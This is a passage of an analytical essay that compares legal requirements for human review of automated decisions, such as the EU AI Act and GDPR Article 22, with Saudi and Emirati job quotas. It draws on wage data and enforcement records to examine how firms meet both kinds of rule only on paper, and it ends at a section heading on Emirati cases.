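# Can Human-in-the-Loop Rules Survive Economic Pressure? Evidence from Gulf Job Quotas and Required Human Review

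## What do human-in-the-loop rules require, and why compare them with job quotas?

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal requirement that a person review, approve or be able to stop what an automated system does. Legislators have written such rules for health insurance, hiring, credit, criminal justice and other fields. In the United States, the legal scholar Ben Green counted more than forty government policies of this kind, a figure cited in the legal survey *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, found that state legislatures have added many more bills since 2025. Most of these rules share a weakness that is more economic than technical, because a person who actually checks an automated decision costs a good deal more than one who only signs it, and an outsider can have trouble telling the two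 apart.

Suppose a health insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for a back operation because the patient has not yet tried physiotherapy. A real reviewer, in this case a doctor, opens the medical file, finds a scanned letter showing that the patient completed twelve weeks of physiotherapy at another clinic the year before, and overrules the recommendation. To do this she needs the file, perhaps twenty minutes, enough training to understand the letter, and the authority to overrule the software without trouble from her manager. A nominal reviewer formally approves decisions without the time, information or authority to judge them. In this case, he would approve the refusal from a summary screen that shows the software's recommendation.

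The insurer's records look much the same whether the review is real or nominal, with a named physician, a date and a completed review. If the software had been right about the physiotherapy, the two entries would be identical, because the real reviewer would also have confirmed the refusal. But real review costs far more. A doctor who spends twenty minutes on each claim gets through 24 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends a minute on each gets through 480. An insurer with 4,800 refusals a day would need 200 real reviewers or ten nominal ones. These figures are invented, but any large difference in time per case produces a similar gap. Using the ten nominal reviewers is an example of paper compliance, which means meeting what a rule records or counts without doing what it is meant to achieve, and which need not involve a forged document or even a lie.

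### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a machine, and a designer can route the circuit through a person. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that a decision about a loan or a claim has no such circuit, and that the metaphor hides what the person does. The vocabulary is still used, and it does distinguish some real differences in the person's position.

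A person is in the loop when she approves each decision before it takes effect, as the insurer's doctor does. A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but the system carries on if she does nothing. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews overall figures, such as each hospital's monthly refusal rate, without handling individual cases. The human is said to be off the loop when nobody does any of this.

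These positions describe where a person stands in the process, but not whether she is effective there. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop narrowly, as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, which leaves out the people who design or inspect the system. They deliberately do not require the individual to be effective, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Other scholars count only meaningful involvement, and by their definition the insurer with the nominal reviewer is running a fully automated system. Inattention has the same effect whether a person is in the loop or on it. The doctor who signs approvals without reading and the monitor who never intervenes both let every decision through.

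### Three types of rule

The wording of these laws varies widely. Khan lists bills that call for "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "involvement" or "intervention", often without saying how these terms differ. Sorting the laws by when the person gets involved is more useful.

Some rules require a person to make the decision. A Washington state law passed in 2026 will require a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Rules of this type are the most expensive for firms because the amount of review grows with the number of denials. A California bill on employment decisions would go further by requiring the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker, so the reviewer would have to do more than approve the software's recommendation.

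Other rules require only that a person be able to intervene. The European Union's AI Act, described below, is mostly of this type. Under such rules, the firm must give someone the means to override or stop the system, but the firm largely decides how often that person checks it.

A rule may also require that a person be available on appeal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an example. When a firm relies on a contract or consent to make a significant decision by automated means alone, the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. This tends to be the cheapest type because the reviewer sees only disputed cases, but it leaves uncorrected any error that the affected person does not notice or lacks the energy to fight.

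Some laws exempt a business from a duty if a person is involved. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so, as Wilson and colleagues point out, a system with some human involvement can fall outside its protection, and the public may learn very little about what the person does. Khan found American bills under which a business need not disclose its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, and warns that a cursory review can become an "escape clause". It may then be worth paying a nominal reviewer just to avoid these duties, at least until a court finds her role too small to count.

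### What the EU AI Act asks, and when

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and applies its oversight duties to the high-risk ones. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring, exam scoring, and safety components in transport. The duties fall on both the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

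Providers come under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, its online text of the law as amended to July 2026, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be in a position to:

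- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or reverse what it has produced;
- halt it safely.

These provisions concern what the overseer can do. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result in only one situation, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

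The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This describes the insurer's real reviewer fairly well. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. But neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload, or an expected rate of disagreement, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An inspector can confirm that a firm has appointed and trained a reviewer much more easily than that she has time to examine the cases. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a commentary from a professional association for privacy staff, describes compliance teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves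 oversight. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a survey, but it shows how early the habit of relying on such evidence can form.

Neither duty applies yet. High-risk systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit (Annex III of the Act) were to come under both articles on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation (Annex I). The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October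 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Under the amended law, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore stay outside both articles indefinitely. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation also softened firms' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Firms must now take measures to support that understanding, a change the legislators justified by citing the burden on smaller companies. Cost has therefore already shaped the text of these rules, before any deployer has had to decide how to comply with them.

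### What the person is for

Lawmakers seldom explain why they want a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and acting as a backstop when a machine fails. Four purposes are most relevant to comparing real and nominal reviewers: catching errors, assigning responsibility, respecting the person affected, and preserving jobs. A nominal reviewer undermines some of these more than others.

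A reviewer who changes nothing leaves the software's error rate where it was, and the experience of Michigan's unemployment agency suggests how much that can matter. Its MIDAS system accused benefit claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and began taking tax refunds and wages when no answer came, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. This was not a controlled experiment, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, and 44 percent is still a high error rate. A reviewer who changes nothing may even do harm if her presence reassures an agency that would otherwise have hesitated to use a faulty system.

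Responsibility is a more awkward case, because a nominal reviewer does supply a name, but it belongs to someone with no control over the outcome. Khan borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system fails. For example, after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. A confusing new navigation system had contributed to the crash, yet Crootof and colleagues report that nobody responsible for developing or deploying it had faced any known consequence, and that the Navy later bought a modified version for its other destroyers. If blame falls on the reviewer, the firm that gave her too little time has less reason to give her more.

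Respect for the person affected depends partly on what that person believes. Many Europeans hold that a machine making a significant decision alone treats someone as an object, and that a human being owes them a hearing and a reason. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Because a doctor signs the refusal letter, a nominal reviewer can restore the appearance of legitimacy at almost no cost, and the patient with the back injury may never find out that he had no hearing.

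The remaining purpose is to protect jobs. Crootof and colleagues call people kept on for this purpose "warm bodies", and unions that support human-in-the-loop bills often say openly that they want protection against job losses. Even a nominal reviewer draws a salary, so for her the purpose is met. But in the insurer's case there are only ten such salaries in place of two hundred, and the work now requires much less skill and may eventually pay less.

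When a legislature doesn't say why it requires human review, a firm that complies only on paper can defend itself more easily, because it can point to any purpose its nominal reviewer still serves.

### Why job quotas

Some governments have long required firms to employ people they would not otherwise have hired. Private employers in the Gulf states rely heavily on foreign workers, who usually cost them less than citizens do, and governments have responded with quotas for employing citizens. Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat system, begun in 2011, grades firms by their share of Saudi employees. The United Arab Emirates' Emiratisation programme sets targets for employing citizens in private firms. Many employers hired and trained citizens in earnest, but others met the requirement with nominal hires, citizens who are registered as employees but do no real work. This practice is also called phantom, ghost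 or fake employment.

Under both job quotas and human-in-the-loop rules, the state requires a person whom the firm would not otherwise pay for, and it can count people more easily than it can observe their work. A payroll register shows that a Saudi citizen is on the staff, and a review log shows that a physician approved a refusal, but neither shows what the person did all day. Saudi Arabia now has both kinds of requirement. Ben Aziz's *The AI jobs panic is colliding with a stubborn reality* describes a framework, published by the country's data and AI authority in November 2025, that obliges public bodies to provide human oversight before AI tools reach citizens.

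The comparison is a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, since rules with a shared structure can have different results. An insurer may lose lawsuits and customers over bad refusals, so it has some reason of its own to want real checking, while a firm with an unwanted quota hire may have no similar reason to want real work. The most useful evidence is the override rate, the share of a system's decisions that its human reviewers change. If reviewers with heavy caseloads kept finding and correcting the software's mistakes without an inspector testing them, the Gulf record would be a poor guide to required human review. It would be a good guide if overrides dwindled while the mistakes remained, and recovered only once somebody began to examine the work itself.

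## How do the Gulf quotas work, and what did they achieve?

In 2011 foreigners held about 90 percent of Saudi Arabia's private-sector jobs outside the oil industry. *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017) cites official figures of 40 percent unemployment among Saudis aged 20 to 25 that year. Employers had plenty of vacancies but preferred to fill them from abroad.

Saudis' higher pay was the most obvious reason. The median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median immigrant, and a gap of 89 percent remained after controlling for occupation (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan, 2021, *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes*). Saudis could hold out for such pay because government jobs paid more and had shorter hours and better pensions.

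Foreign workers were also easier to control. Under the sponsorship system that Gulf governments ran from the 1960s, a foreign worker generally could not change employers without the current employer's consent. Hertog (2014), in *Arab Gulf States*, argues that this tends to keep foreigners' wages below the value of what they produce and leaves them little bargaining power. Citizens can resign and join a competitor, so a firm that trains them risks losing what it spent on the training.

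Hiring a first Saudi employee could be especially expensive. Peck found that 74 percent of firms employed no Saudis, so they had no contacts through whom to recruit them. The law then also required firms that hired Saudi women to give them separate work spaces and a separate entrance.

### Quotas before 2011

Governments had tried to override these preferences for decades. Saudi Arabia first wrote employment quotas into law in the late 1940s. A much stricter labour law in 1969 required Saudis to make up 75 percent of each firm's workforce and receive 51 percent of its wages (Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan 2021, *The Quest for Increased Saudization*). Decree 50 of 1995 instead required every company with more than 20 employees to raise its Saudi share by five percentage points a year, so a firm that started at 10 percent would have needed eight years to reach the eventual target of 50 percent.

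Most industries could not do this. Hertog describes officials who read the decree differently and companies that negotiated their own figures with the local labour office. In the mid-2000s the government tried to pressure firms by issuing fewer work visas, but it gave in to lobbying, particularly from building contractors. Bahrain adopted similar annual increases in 1995 and Kuwait set quotas by sector, but firms in both countries often missed them. Saudi Arabia restated the 75 percent quota in its 2005 labour law, but six years later the share of Saudis in private firms was 8.7 percent.

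Firms have little reason to fake compliance with a quota they can ignore or negotiate down. Nitaqat gave them a reason by attaching consequences to how many Saudis they employed.

### How Nitaqat works

The Saudi Ministry of Labour launched Nitaqat (Arabic for "bands") in June 2011 and began to apply sanctions that September. The ministry sorted firms into 41 industries and several size groups, and at first exempted those with fewer than ten employees. It set three cut-offs for the Saudi share of staff in each combination of industry and size, which divided the firms into four colour bands. A firm had to be in the Green band or higher to comply.

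The cut-offs varied a good deal. The table shows those for medium-sized firms (50 to 499 employees) in construction (from Peck) and in wholesale and retail (from Cortés and colleagues).

| Band | Saudi share, construction | Saudi share, wholesale and retail | Main consequence for visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0–2% | 0–4% | No new visas; no renewals from November 2011 |
| Yellow | 2–6% | 5–16% | One new visa for every two workers who leave the country; no renewals from February 2012 |
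| Green | 6–28% | 17–33% | Applications as usual |
| Platinum | 28% or more | 34% or more | Unrestricted approval of new visas |

The ministry began counting Saudis from the social insurance register and foreigners from visa records, instead of relying on what firms told a local office. It updated both counts every week and scored each firm on a 13-week moving average, so a firm gained little by hiring Saudis for a few days.

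Sanctions followed automatically from the score. A firm that depends on foreign staff and cannot renew their visas will eventually run out of staff. Its foreign employees could also leave for a Green or Platinum firm without permission, so their employer lost the hold that sponsorship had given it. Peck's account suggests that the ministry intended to make it prohibitively difficult for a firm that stayed Red to remain in business.

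Nitaqat was therefore far more exact than the oversight articles of the EU's AI Act. Every Saudi firm knew the percentage it had to reach and what would happen if it fell short. But the percentage measured how many of a firm's registered employees were Saudi, not whether they did any work.

### One construction firm

Peck gives the example of a medium-sized construction firm with 5 Saudi employees and 95 foreign ones. Its Saudi share is 5 percent, which makes it Yellow, and it needs 6 percent to turn Green. Hiring one more Saudi on ordinary terms would raise the share to 5.94 percent (6 out of 101), just short of the threshold. Hiring two would be enough (7 out of 102, or 6.9 percent). The firm could also turn Green without hiring anyone by dismissing 17 foreign workers, which would leave 5 Saudis among 83 staff, or slightly over 6 percent.

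A single hire could do it too, because the ministry weighted employees differently. It counted a disabled Saudi as four employees and a former prisoner as two, for up to four people in each group, and a part-time worker as half. If the firm hired one disabled Saudi, its score would become 9 out of 101, or about 8.9 percent, which is comfortably Green. Because of the moving average, it would take about four weeks to cross the line.

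The weighting gave employers a reason to hire people they might otherwise overlook. The firm may well give its new employee a proper job, but its score would be the same if he stayed at home. By paying one salary, the firm regains normal visa services for its 95 foreign workers, which is worth the money even if the new employee produces nothing.

### Peck's estimates

The ministry meant to set the cut-offs so that slightly less than half of firms would comply from the start. But by Peck's figures, 84 percent of the 116,873 firms in the programme started in Red or Yellow, largely because so many employed no Saudis. Sixteen months later, 56 percent of the Yellow firms and 37 percent of the Red ones had reached Green. Another 31 percent of the Red firms had disappeared from the data.

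Some of these firms would have hired Saudis or closed anyway, so Peck used two methods to isolate the effect of the quotas. The regression kink design concentrates on firms near the line between Yellow and Green. If Q is a firm's quota and S its Saudi share at the start, the increase it has to make is

max(Q − S, 0).

With a quota of 6 percent, a firm that starts at 7 percent has to do nothing, one at 5 percent must add one percentage point, and one at 3 percent must add three. The required increase is zero for firms above the quota and grows steadily the further a firm starts below it. Firms just above and just below the quota were otherwise similar, and they did not know in advance where it would be set. If the relationship between a firm's starting share and its later hiring bends exactly at the quota, the quota is the likely cause.

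Peck found that firms just below the quota hired about 0.24 Saudis for each one they needed, while firms just above it hardly changed their Saudi staff. Each percentage point below the quota also raised a firm's exit rate by about 22 points. Alternative estimates range from 7 to 52 points, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. The effect on exits disappeared among firms that already had at least one Saudi employee, which fits the idea that the first Saudi hire was the expensive one.

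This method's estimates apply only to firms near the line. To estimate the effect of the whole programme, Peck used difference-in-differences, comparing the changes in Red and Yellow firms between July 2011 and October 2012 with the changes in Green firms of the same industry and size. The comparison relies on the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without Nitaqat.

By this estimate, Nitaqat added about 63,000 Saudi jobs at existing firms and another 30,000 at new ones. It also caused about 11,000 firms to close, raising the exit rate from 19 to 28 percent. Existing firms ended up with 948,000 fewer workers than they would have had without the programme, nearly all of them foreign. Private employment still grew from 7.4 to 8.3 million over these months, so most of the 948,000 were jobs that were never created.

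The evidence for lost employment is stronger than the evidence for gains in Saudi jobs. Peck's 90 percent confidence interval for the lost employment runs from 693,000 to 1.2 million jobs. The interval for the 63,000 Saudi jobs runs from a loss of 57,000 to a gain of 184,000, so existing firms may have gained none. The estimated gain also depends heavily on the comparison group, and is 258,000 when measured against all Green firms. Peck prefers the lower figure because Green firms with more Saudis than they needed lost some of them, and a Saudi who moves from a Green firm to a Red one does not add to total Saudi employment. The number of closures may be too high because firms also left the data if they shrank below ten employees or registered again after a merger.

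### Exporters and women

Cortés and colleagues studied exporters of goods other than oil, which should have coped better than most firms. They linked customs records to the ministry's data and to social insurance records, and compared exporters below the quota with exporters above it over the first year. Those below the quota increased their Saudi staff by about 35 percent and cut their foreign staff by about 15 percent. They also became 1.5 percentage points more likely to close and 7 percentage points less likely to export. Those that kept exporting sold about 14 percent less, although that estimate is less precise.

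These firms seem to have complied mainly by hiring low-paid Saudis with at most a high school education, which lowered their average Saudi wage by about 4 percent. The share of women among their Saudi staff more than doubled. Their total wage bill still rose by about 9 percent, even though they had fewer employees, because Saudis cost more.

Lopesciolo and colleagues, of Harvard University's Growth Lab, followed Nitaqat for longer and give it more credit, especially for women. Registered Saudi employment in private firms grew by 233 percent between June 2011 and April 2017, compared with 58 percent for foreigners. Employment among Saudi men had been rising for years, and the trend showed little visible change after 2011. But the share of working-age women with a job, which had risen only from 7 to 9 percent between 1999 and 2011, reached 14 percent by 2017.

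They nevertheless conclude that the unintended consequences "far outweighed the benefits over time". Most of the growth came in the first 16 months, and the new Saudi employees went mainly into low-paid industries. Clerical workers in construction made up 5.5 percent of Saudis new to the private sector in 2010 and 13.5 percent in 2012. Construction firms may have needed the extra clerks, but a desk job is also the easiest kind to add when a firm wants a Saudi on the payroll and has no particular work for him.

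Meanwhile, firms that had employed many Saudis let the Saudi share of their workforce fall. Among those that started above 20 percent, the median firm dropped by 8.4 percentage points within a year. By 2015 firms were converging on the lowest Green band from above as well as from below, so the quota had become a target. Similarly, under a human-in-the-loop rule, an insurer that already reviews more cases than the law requires could cut back to the legal minimum.

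### Where the studies disagree

All three studies find that registered Saudi employment rose, at great expense to firms. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because they share much of their data and Pan is an author of two of them.

The studies differ on whether the costs would last. Peck expected them to ease as firms adjusted and Saudi employees gained experience. Cortés and colleagues found that exporters' losses persisted for at least three years and that their loss of staff, if anything, grew. In a plain-language summary, *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force*, Cortés suggests that firms would probably go back to foreign workers if they could. If so, most employers never came to want the workers the quota made them hire.

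Researchers also disagree about why Green firms shed Saudis. Lopesciolo and colleagues attribute it partly to the foreign workers whom Red and Yellow firms could no longer keep. But Cortés and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of foreign workers changed firms between 2011 and 2012, compared with 13 percent of Saudis. Competition for Saudis, which pushed up their wages, seems the more likely explanation. Peck found no evidence by October 2012 that firms had shrunk to escape the quotas. Lopesciolo and colleagues found some evidence of this by April 2017, but the difference could simply reflect the extra years.

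The payroll data cannot show whether the people registered did any work. Peck says so in a footnote, as do Cortés and colleagues. Lopesciolo and colleagues contradict themselves about nominal hiring. In one footnote, they conclude from a study of workers' careers that it did not get worse after Nitaqat, for women or in general. In another, they report that a comparison of the social insurance register with the national labour force survey showed that a significant percentage of the registered women were only names to fill quotas. The rise in women's employment from 9 to 14 percent comes from the survey, which does not depend on what employers register, so much of it is probably real. The 233 percent growth in registered jobs and Peck's figure of 63,000 could both include any number of nominal hires.

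### The quotas in 2026

Saudi Arabia has kept Nitaqat and tightened it. Since 2014 even the smallest firms have had to employ at least one Saudi, and in 2017 the ministry raised the quotas substantially. To count in full toward a firm's quota, a Saudi must also earn a minimum wage, which will rise to 5,000 riyals a month and then 6,000, according to EconoTimes' *Saudi Arabia Will Raise Nitaqat Wage Thresholds to SR5,000 and SR6,000* (2026).

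The newest rules apply to particular occupations. In April 2026 the government reserved 69 more types of job for Saudis, including data entry and translation (Semafor, *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs*, 2026). A 70 percent quota for project managers takes effect in February 2027 (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia to impose 70% localization on project management roles*, 2026). In November the ministry added a 50 percent quota for 17 financial professions (Diaaeddine, *Saudi Arabia mandates 50% localization in 17 financial professions*, 2026). After a six-month grace period, it covers any firm with at least two people in those professions (Nagraj, *Saudi Arabia tightens rules to boost employment of citizens in finance jobs*, 2026). The state now specifies the job as well as the nationality, although the employer registers the job title.

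Nafis, the Emiratisation scheme that the United Arab Emirates began in 2021, pays benefits to citizens who take private-sector jobs. Semafor credits it with bringing 152,000 Emiratis into private firms. The country has extended the scheme from 2026 to 2040.

Saudi unemployment fell to 6.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and to 9 percent among women, according to The Middle East Observer's *Saudi Arabia Leads GCC into Next Phase of Workforce Nationalisation* (2026). The overall rate was 12.8 percent in 2017. The three studies use data from before 2020, so they cannot show how much of this fall the quotas caused. The ministry's own running total also counts documents, in this case the 419,381 employment contracts for Saudis that Arab News' *More than 419k employment contracts signed, over 258k Saudis join workforce* (2026) reports for the second quarter of 2026.

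## How did firms meet the quotas on paper, and what did enforcement change?

A nominal hire typically has a work permit and a formally complete contract, according to the UAE's Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE, 2025). The firm may even pay him the wage, though it may later take the money back.

### The firm, the citizen and the broker

In *Fake Saudisation* (Al-Marzouq, 2026), an Arabic-language report for the newspaper Al-Watan, young Saudis describe how firms registered them as employees on 4,000 riyals a month (about $1,070). They did no work, kept 1,000 riyals and gave the other 3,000 back.

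A Saudi currently counts in full toward the quota at a wage of 4,000 riyals. The firm therefore gains one full Saudi in the ministry's count for a net wage of 1,000 riyals, plus social insurance contributions on the registered wage. A Saudi who came to work would keep all 4,000 riyals and would also need a desk, a manager and work to do.

Some of the young people said they agreed because they had failed to find a job and needed an income for the time being, while others liked having money every month without hours or duties. Al-Marzouq also describes a man whose many job applications had led nowhere, even though he had run production lines for more than 15 years.

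*Sham Emiratisation Brokers Tempt Jobseekers* (Al-Hammadi, 2026), an Arabic-language report in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, describes brokers in the UAE who approach jobseekers, especially women, and offer to register them in nominal jobs at private firms. The broker's commission is 3,500 dirhams (about $950) per person, and the contract states a monthly salary of 6,000 dirhams. By January 2023, MoHRE had forbidden employers to post fake job openings (*United Arab Emirates*, by the law firm Fragomen, 2023), so a firm looking for a nominal hire has good reason to search privately. The fixed commission suggests an established trade, but the report is based on warnings from lawyers and citizens, which don't show how large the trade is.

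Ali Al-Hazmi, a commentator on workforce development whom Al-Marzouq interviewed, describes two other ways firms can evade a quota, neither of which requires a nominal hire. A firm can have a subcontractor supply a foreign worker for a job reserved for Saudis, or it can register a foreign accountant or sales representative as a general technician. False job titles are more useful under Saudi Arabia's newest quotas, which apply to particular occupations, than they were when the ministry counted only nationality.

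### Why nobody complains

Nobody involved in a nominal hire has a reason to complain, whereas an employee whose wages are withheld knows about it and has a reason to report it. The firm gets its visas or avoids a fine, the citizen gets an income, and the broker gets a commission. The firm's foreign employees benefit too if their own visas depend on the quota.

Fake hiring harms people outside the firm, including citizens who wanted a real job. It also harms companies that spend money on recruiting and training Emiratis, according to a ministry statement reported in *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases in first half* (Al Amir, 2026). But a jobseeker cannot know that a firm would have hired her if it had not found someone to register instead. The registered citizen also loses, because he gains no experience, but he may not notice this until he applies for another job.

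The law also discourages the best witness, the person who accepted the fake job, from coming forward. In *Fake Emiratisation* (Al Nassi, 2024), the ministry official in charge of inspection says that penalties apply both to companies and to individuals who accept such offers. The UAE has recovered more than $600,000 paid to 107 Emiratis for fake jobs, or about $5,600 per person, according to Al-Monitor's *What is Emiratization and how did UAE recover $600,000 from 'fake hires?'* (2023). The threat of repayment may well persuade some people to refuse an offer, but it also gives anyone who has already accepted one a strong reason to keep quiet, even after a quarrel with the employer. Al Nassi still relies on citizens to turn down such offers and report them. Al-Hazmi wants Saudi Arabia to protect people who report violations.

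Human review of automated decisions has an advantage here, because a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses his claim has a reason to complain, even if he never learns how the doctor reviewed it.

Subsidies, as well as quotas, can encourage nominal employment, as they did in Kuwait. Since 2001 the state has paid an allowance to Kuwaitis who work in the private sector, and by 2011 more than 50,000 of about 70,000 such employees received it. In 2013 it was worth about $2,800 a month to an unmarried university graduate. Hertog reports that some Kuwaitis, notably housewives, claimed the allowance through phantom jobs, although much of the registered employment appears genuine. A citizen registered in a phantom job gains directly from the allowance, and the employer need not pay any wages.

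### What the Saudi wage records show

The best data on nominal hiring come from the wages that Saudi firms reported to the social insurance agency. From 2012 a Saudi had to earn at least 1,500 riyals a month to count toward the Nitaqat quota, and in 2013 the government doubled this to 3,000 riyals. Abou Daher (2020) examined how reported wages changed between 2009 and 2018 in *Concentration of Saudi Employees within the Nitaqat Minimum Wage*, a brief for the Saudi non-profit Alnahda.

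Saudis' wages in private firms moved to the 3,000-riyal threshold almost at once. Most Saudis in these firms had earned less than that before 2013, but that year hardly any did. Of those who earned less in 2012, 63 percent moved into the band from 3,000 to 3,500 riyals. Abou Daher used a band because some firms might register people slightly above the threshold to look less suspicious.

In 2018, 52 percent of Saudi employees in private firms still earned wages within the band (43 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women). In the United States that year, 2.1 percent of hourly paid workers earned the federal minimum wage or less. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Saudi band is 500 riyals wide and the American minimum is low relative to American wages. Even so, it is unusual for half of a country's citizens in private firms to earn almost the same wage.

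Abou Daher offers three possible explanations. Many of the jobs may be real but poorly paid. Firms may pay higher wages but report only 3,000 riyals to save on social insurance. Or the workers may be ghost employees, who are on the payroll but do not work.

The register would show an employer, a starting date and a wage of 3,000 riyals for each of three hypothetical workers: a school-leaver who earns that wage folding clothes in a shop, an accountant who earns 7,000 riyals but whose employer reports 3,000, and a student who does no real work and has never visited the firm that employs him.

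Data on education and work experience are of only limited help in telling real jobs from those that existed only on paper. In 2018, 88 percent of the people in the band had a high school education or less, and 57 percent had worked for two years or less. One would expect to find such people in ordinary low-paid jobs, but they are also the most likely to accept 1,000 riyals for staying at home.

How quickly new employees left is more suggestive. Of the men hired at this wage between 2013 and 2015, 21 percent left the private sector within a year and another 18 percent left in their second year. Of the women, 27 percent left within a year (28 percent in the brief's summary) and another 17 percent left in their second year. Among those who stayed at least two years, 58 percent of the men and 72 percent of the women never had a raise.

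Abou Daher thinks such short employment might be a sign of ghost hiring. A firm could, for example, register someone to escape the Red band and drop him once it had found another way to comply. But young people also quit badly paid jobs, and women may have interrupted their careers for other reasons. It would help to know how quickly Saudis hired at 5,000 or 6,000 riyals left, but the brief does not make that comparison.

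The 52 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of nominal hiring. It isn't a strict upper limit either, since a firm could register a ghost worker at a higher wage, though it would have little reason to.

### Construction, and the extra credit for women

Drawing on interviews, Hertog describes firms that formally employed Saudis at low wages and told them to stay at home, and reports that this was especially common in construction. The number of Saudis registered there rose from about 150,000 before Nitaqat to about 300,000 in late 2012. Construction firms work largely for the government, so they could expect to recover the cost of unwanted employees by charging more for future public contracts.

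A successful quota would also produce a rapid increase, and Hertog says the scale of the evasion is unclear. But some evidence points to evasion in construction. Lopesciolo and colleagues found a jump in construction clerks. In Abou Daher's data, construction employed 23 percent of all the women in the threshold wage band in 2018, more than any industry except trade and retail. Some of these women surely did office work, but the share is still surprising for an industry that had employed few Saudi women before the quotas.

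Nitaqat at first gave firms extra credit for employing Saudi women, to overcome employers' reluctance to hire them. The credit may have done this in some firms, but firms could also get it for women who were on the payroll and did no work. According to Hertog, the credit seems to have led to particularly widespread phantom employment of women, and the government abandoned it.

### From headcount to contracts

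Saudi governments have responded to paper compliance by checking more documents. At first a firm could satisfy Nitaqat by registering someone at a very low wage. The wage thresholds of 2012 and 2013 made this more expensive, at least on paper. Abou Daher's data show that firms reported higher wages within months, but a higher reported wage did not prove that the employee worked or kept the money.

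The government then began to monitor salary payments through the Wage Protection System, which requires firms to disclose what they pay. The system covered the largest firms first, in 2013 and 2014, and extended to smaller ones from 2017. Between 2013 and 2018, the share of Saudis in the threshold band fell by 11 percentage points in large firms (500 to 2,999 employees) but stayed high in small ones. This timing fits the idea that monitoring forced large firms to report wages they had been understating, although Abou Daher notes that some firms may have become more willing to pay Saudis well.

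Wage monitoring is much less effective when the firm and the citizen cooperate. The firm can transfer 4,000 riyals on the correct day, and the employee can return 3,000 in cash. The payment record then shows the transfer accurately but omits the refund. The refunds that Al-Marzouq describes would get around wage monitoring, but that does not prove they began in response to it, since employers could have demanded refunds earlier.

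Since April 2026 the ministry has also required authenticated contracts, which the employer and employee both confirm on its online platform. This should help stop firms from registering people without their knowledge or inventing terms they never accepted. It does little about nominal hires who have agreed to the arrangement, because they will confirm the contract just as real employees would. Al-Marzouq published the young people's accounts in October 2026, six months after the change, but it is unclear from the report when their firms registered them.

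The coming increase in the wage threshold to 5,000 riyals, and later 6,000, has a similar weakness. A firm that now takes back 3,000 riyals from a worker could take back 4,000 and still pay the same net wage of 1,000. Higher insurance contributions would make nominal hiring somewhat more expensive, but by much less than the full wage increase an honest employer would pay.

These measures changed how firms behaved. Hertog thought in 2014 that compliance with the ministry's rules had increased drastically since Nitaqat began, and in Abou Daher's data, firms respond quickly to whatever the ministry measures.

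Somebody has to visit a firm to find out whether a registered employee does any work. In the first quarter of 2026, the Saudi ministry made about 132,000 visits to check compliance with its employment quotas and examined 91,000 suspected cases. Al-Marzouq reports that the ministry confirmed 13,509 violations involving improper employment relationships, or 14.8 percent of the cases examined. The ministry removed the employees involved from the firms' Nitaqat scores and withdrew or cancelled more than 7,200 visas.

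The low confirmation rate could mean that most of the suspicions were wrong, or that nominal employment is hard to prove, since a firm can claim that an absent employee is ill or visiting a customer. In the UAE, Rashid Al-Hafiti told Al-Hammadi that investigators check both whether the employee comes to the workplace and what he does there. That takes far more effort than comparing two databases. Al-Hazmi wants more field inspections and software that looks for mismatches between people's registered job titles and their actual duties.

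### The Emirati cases

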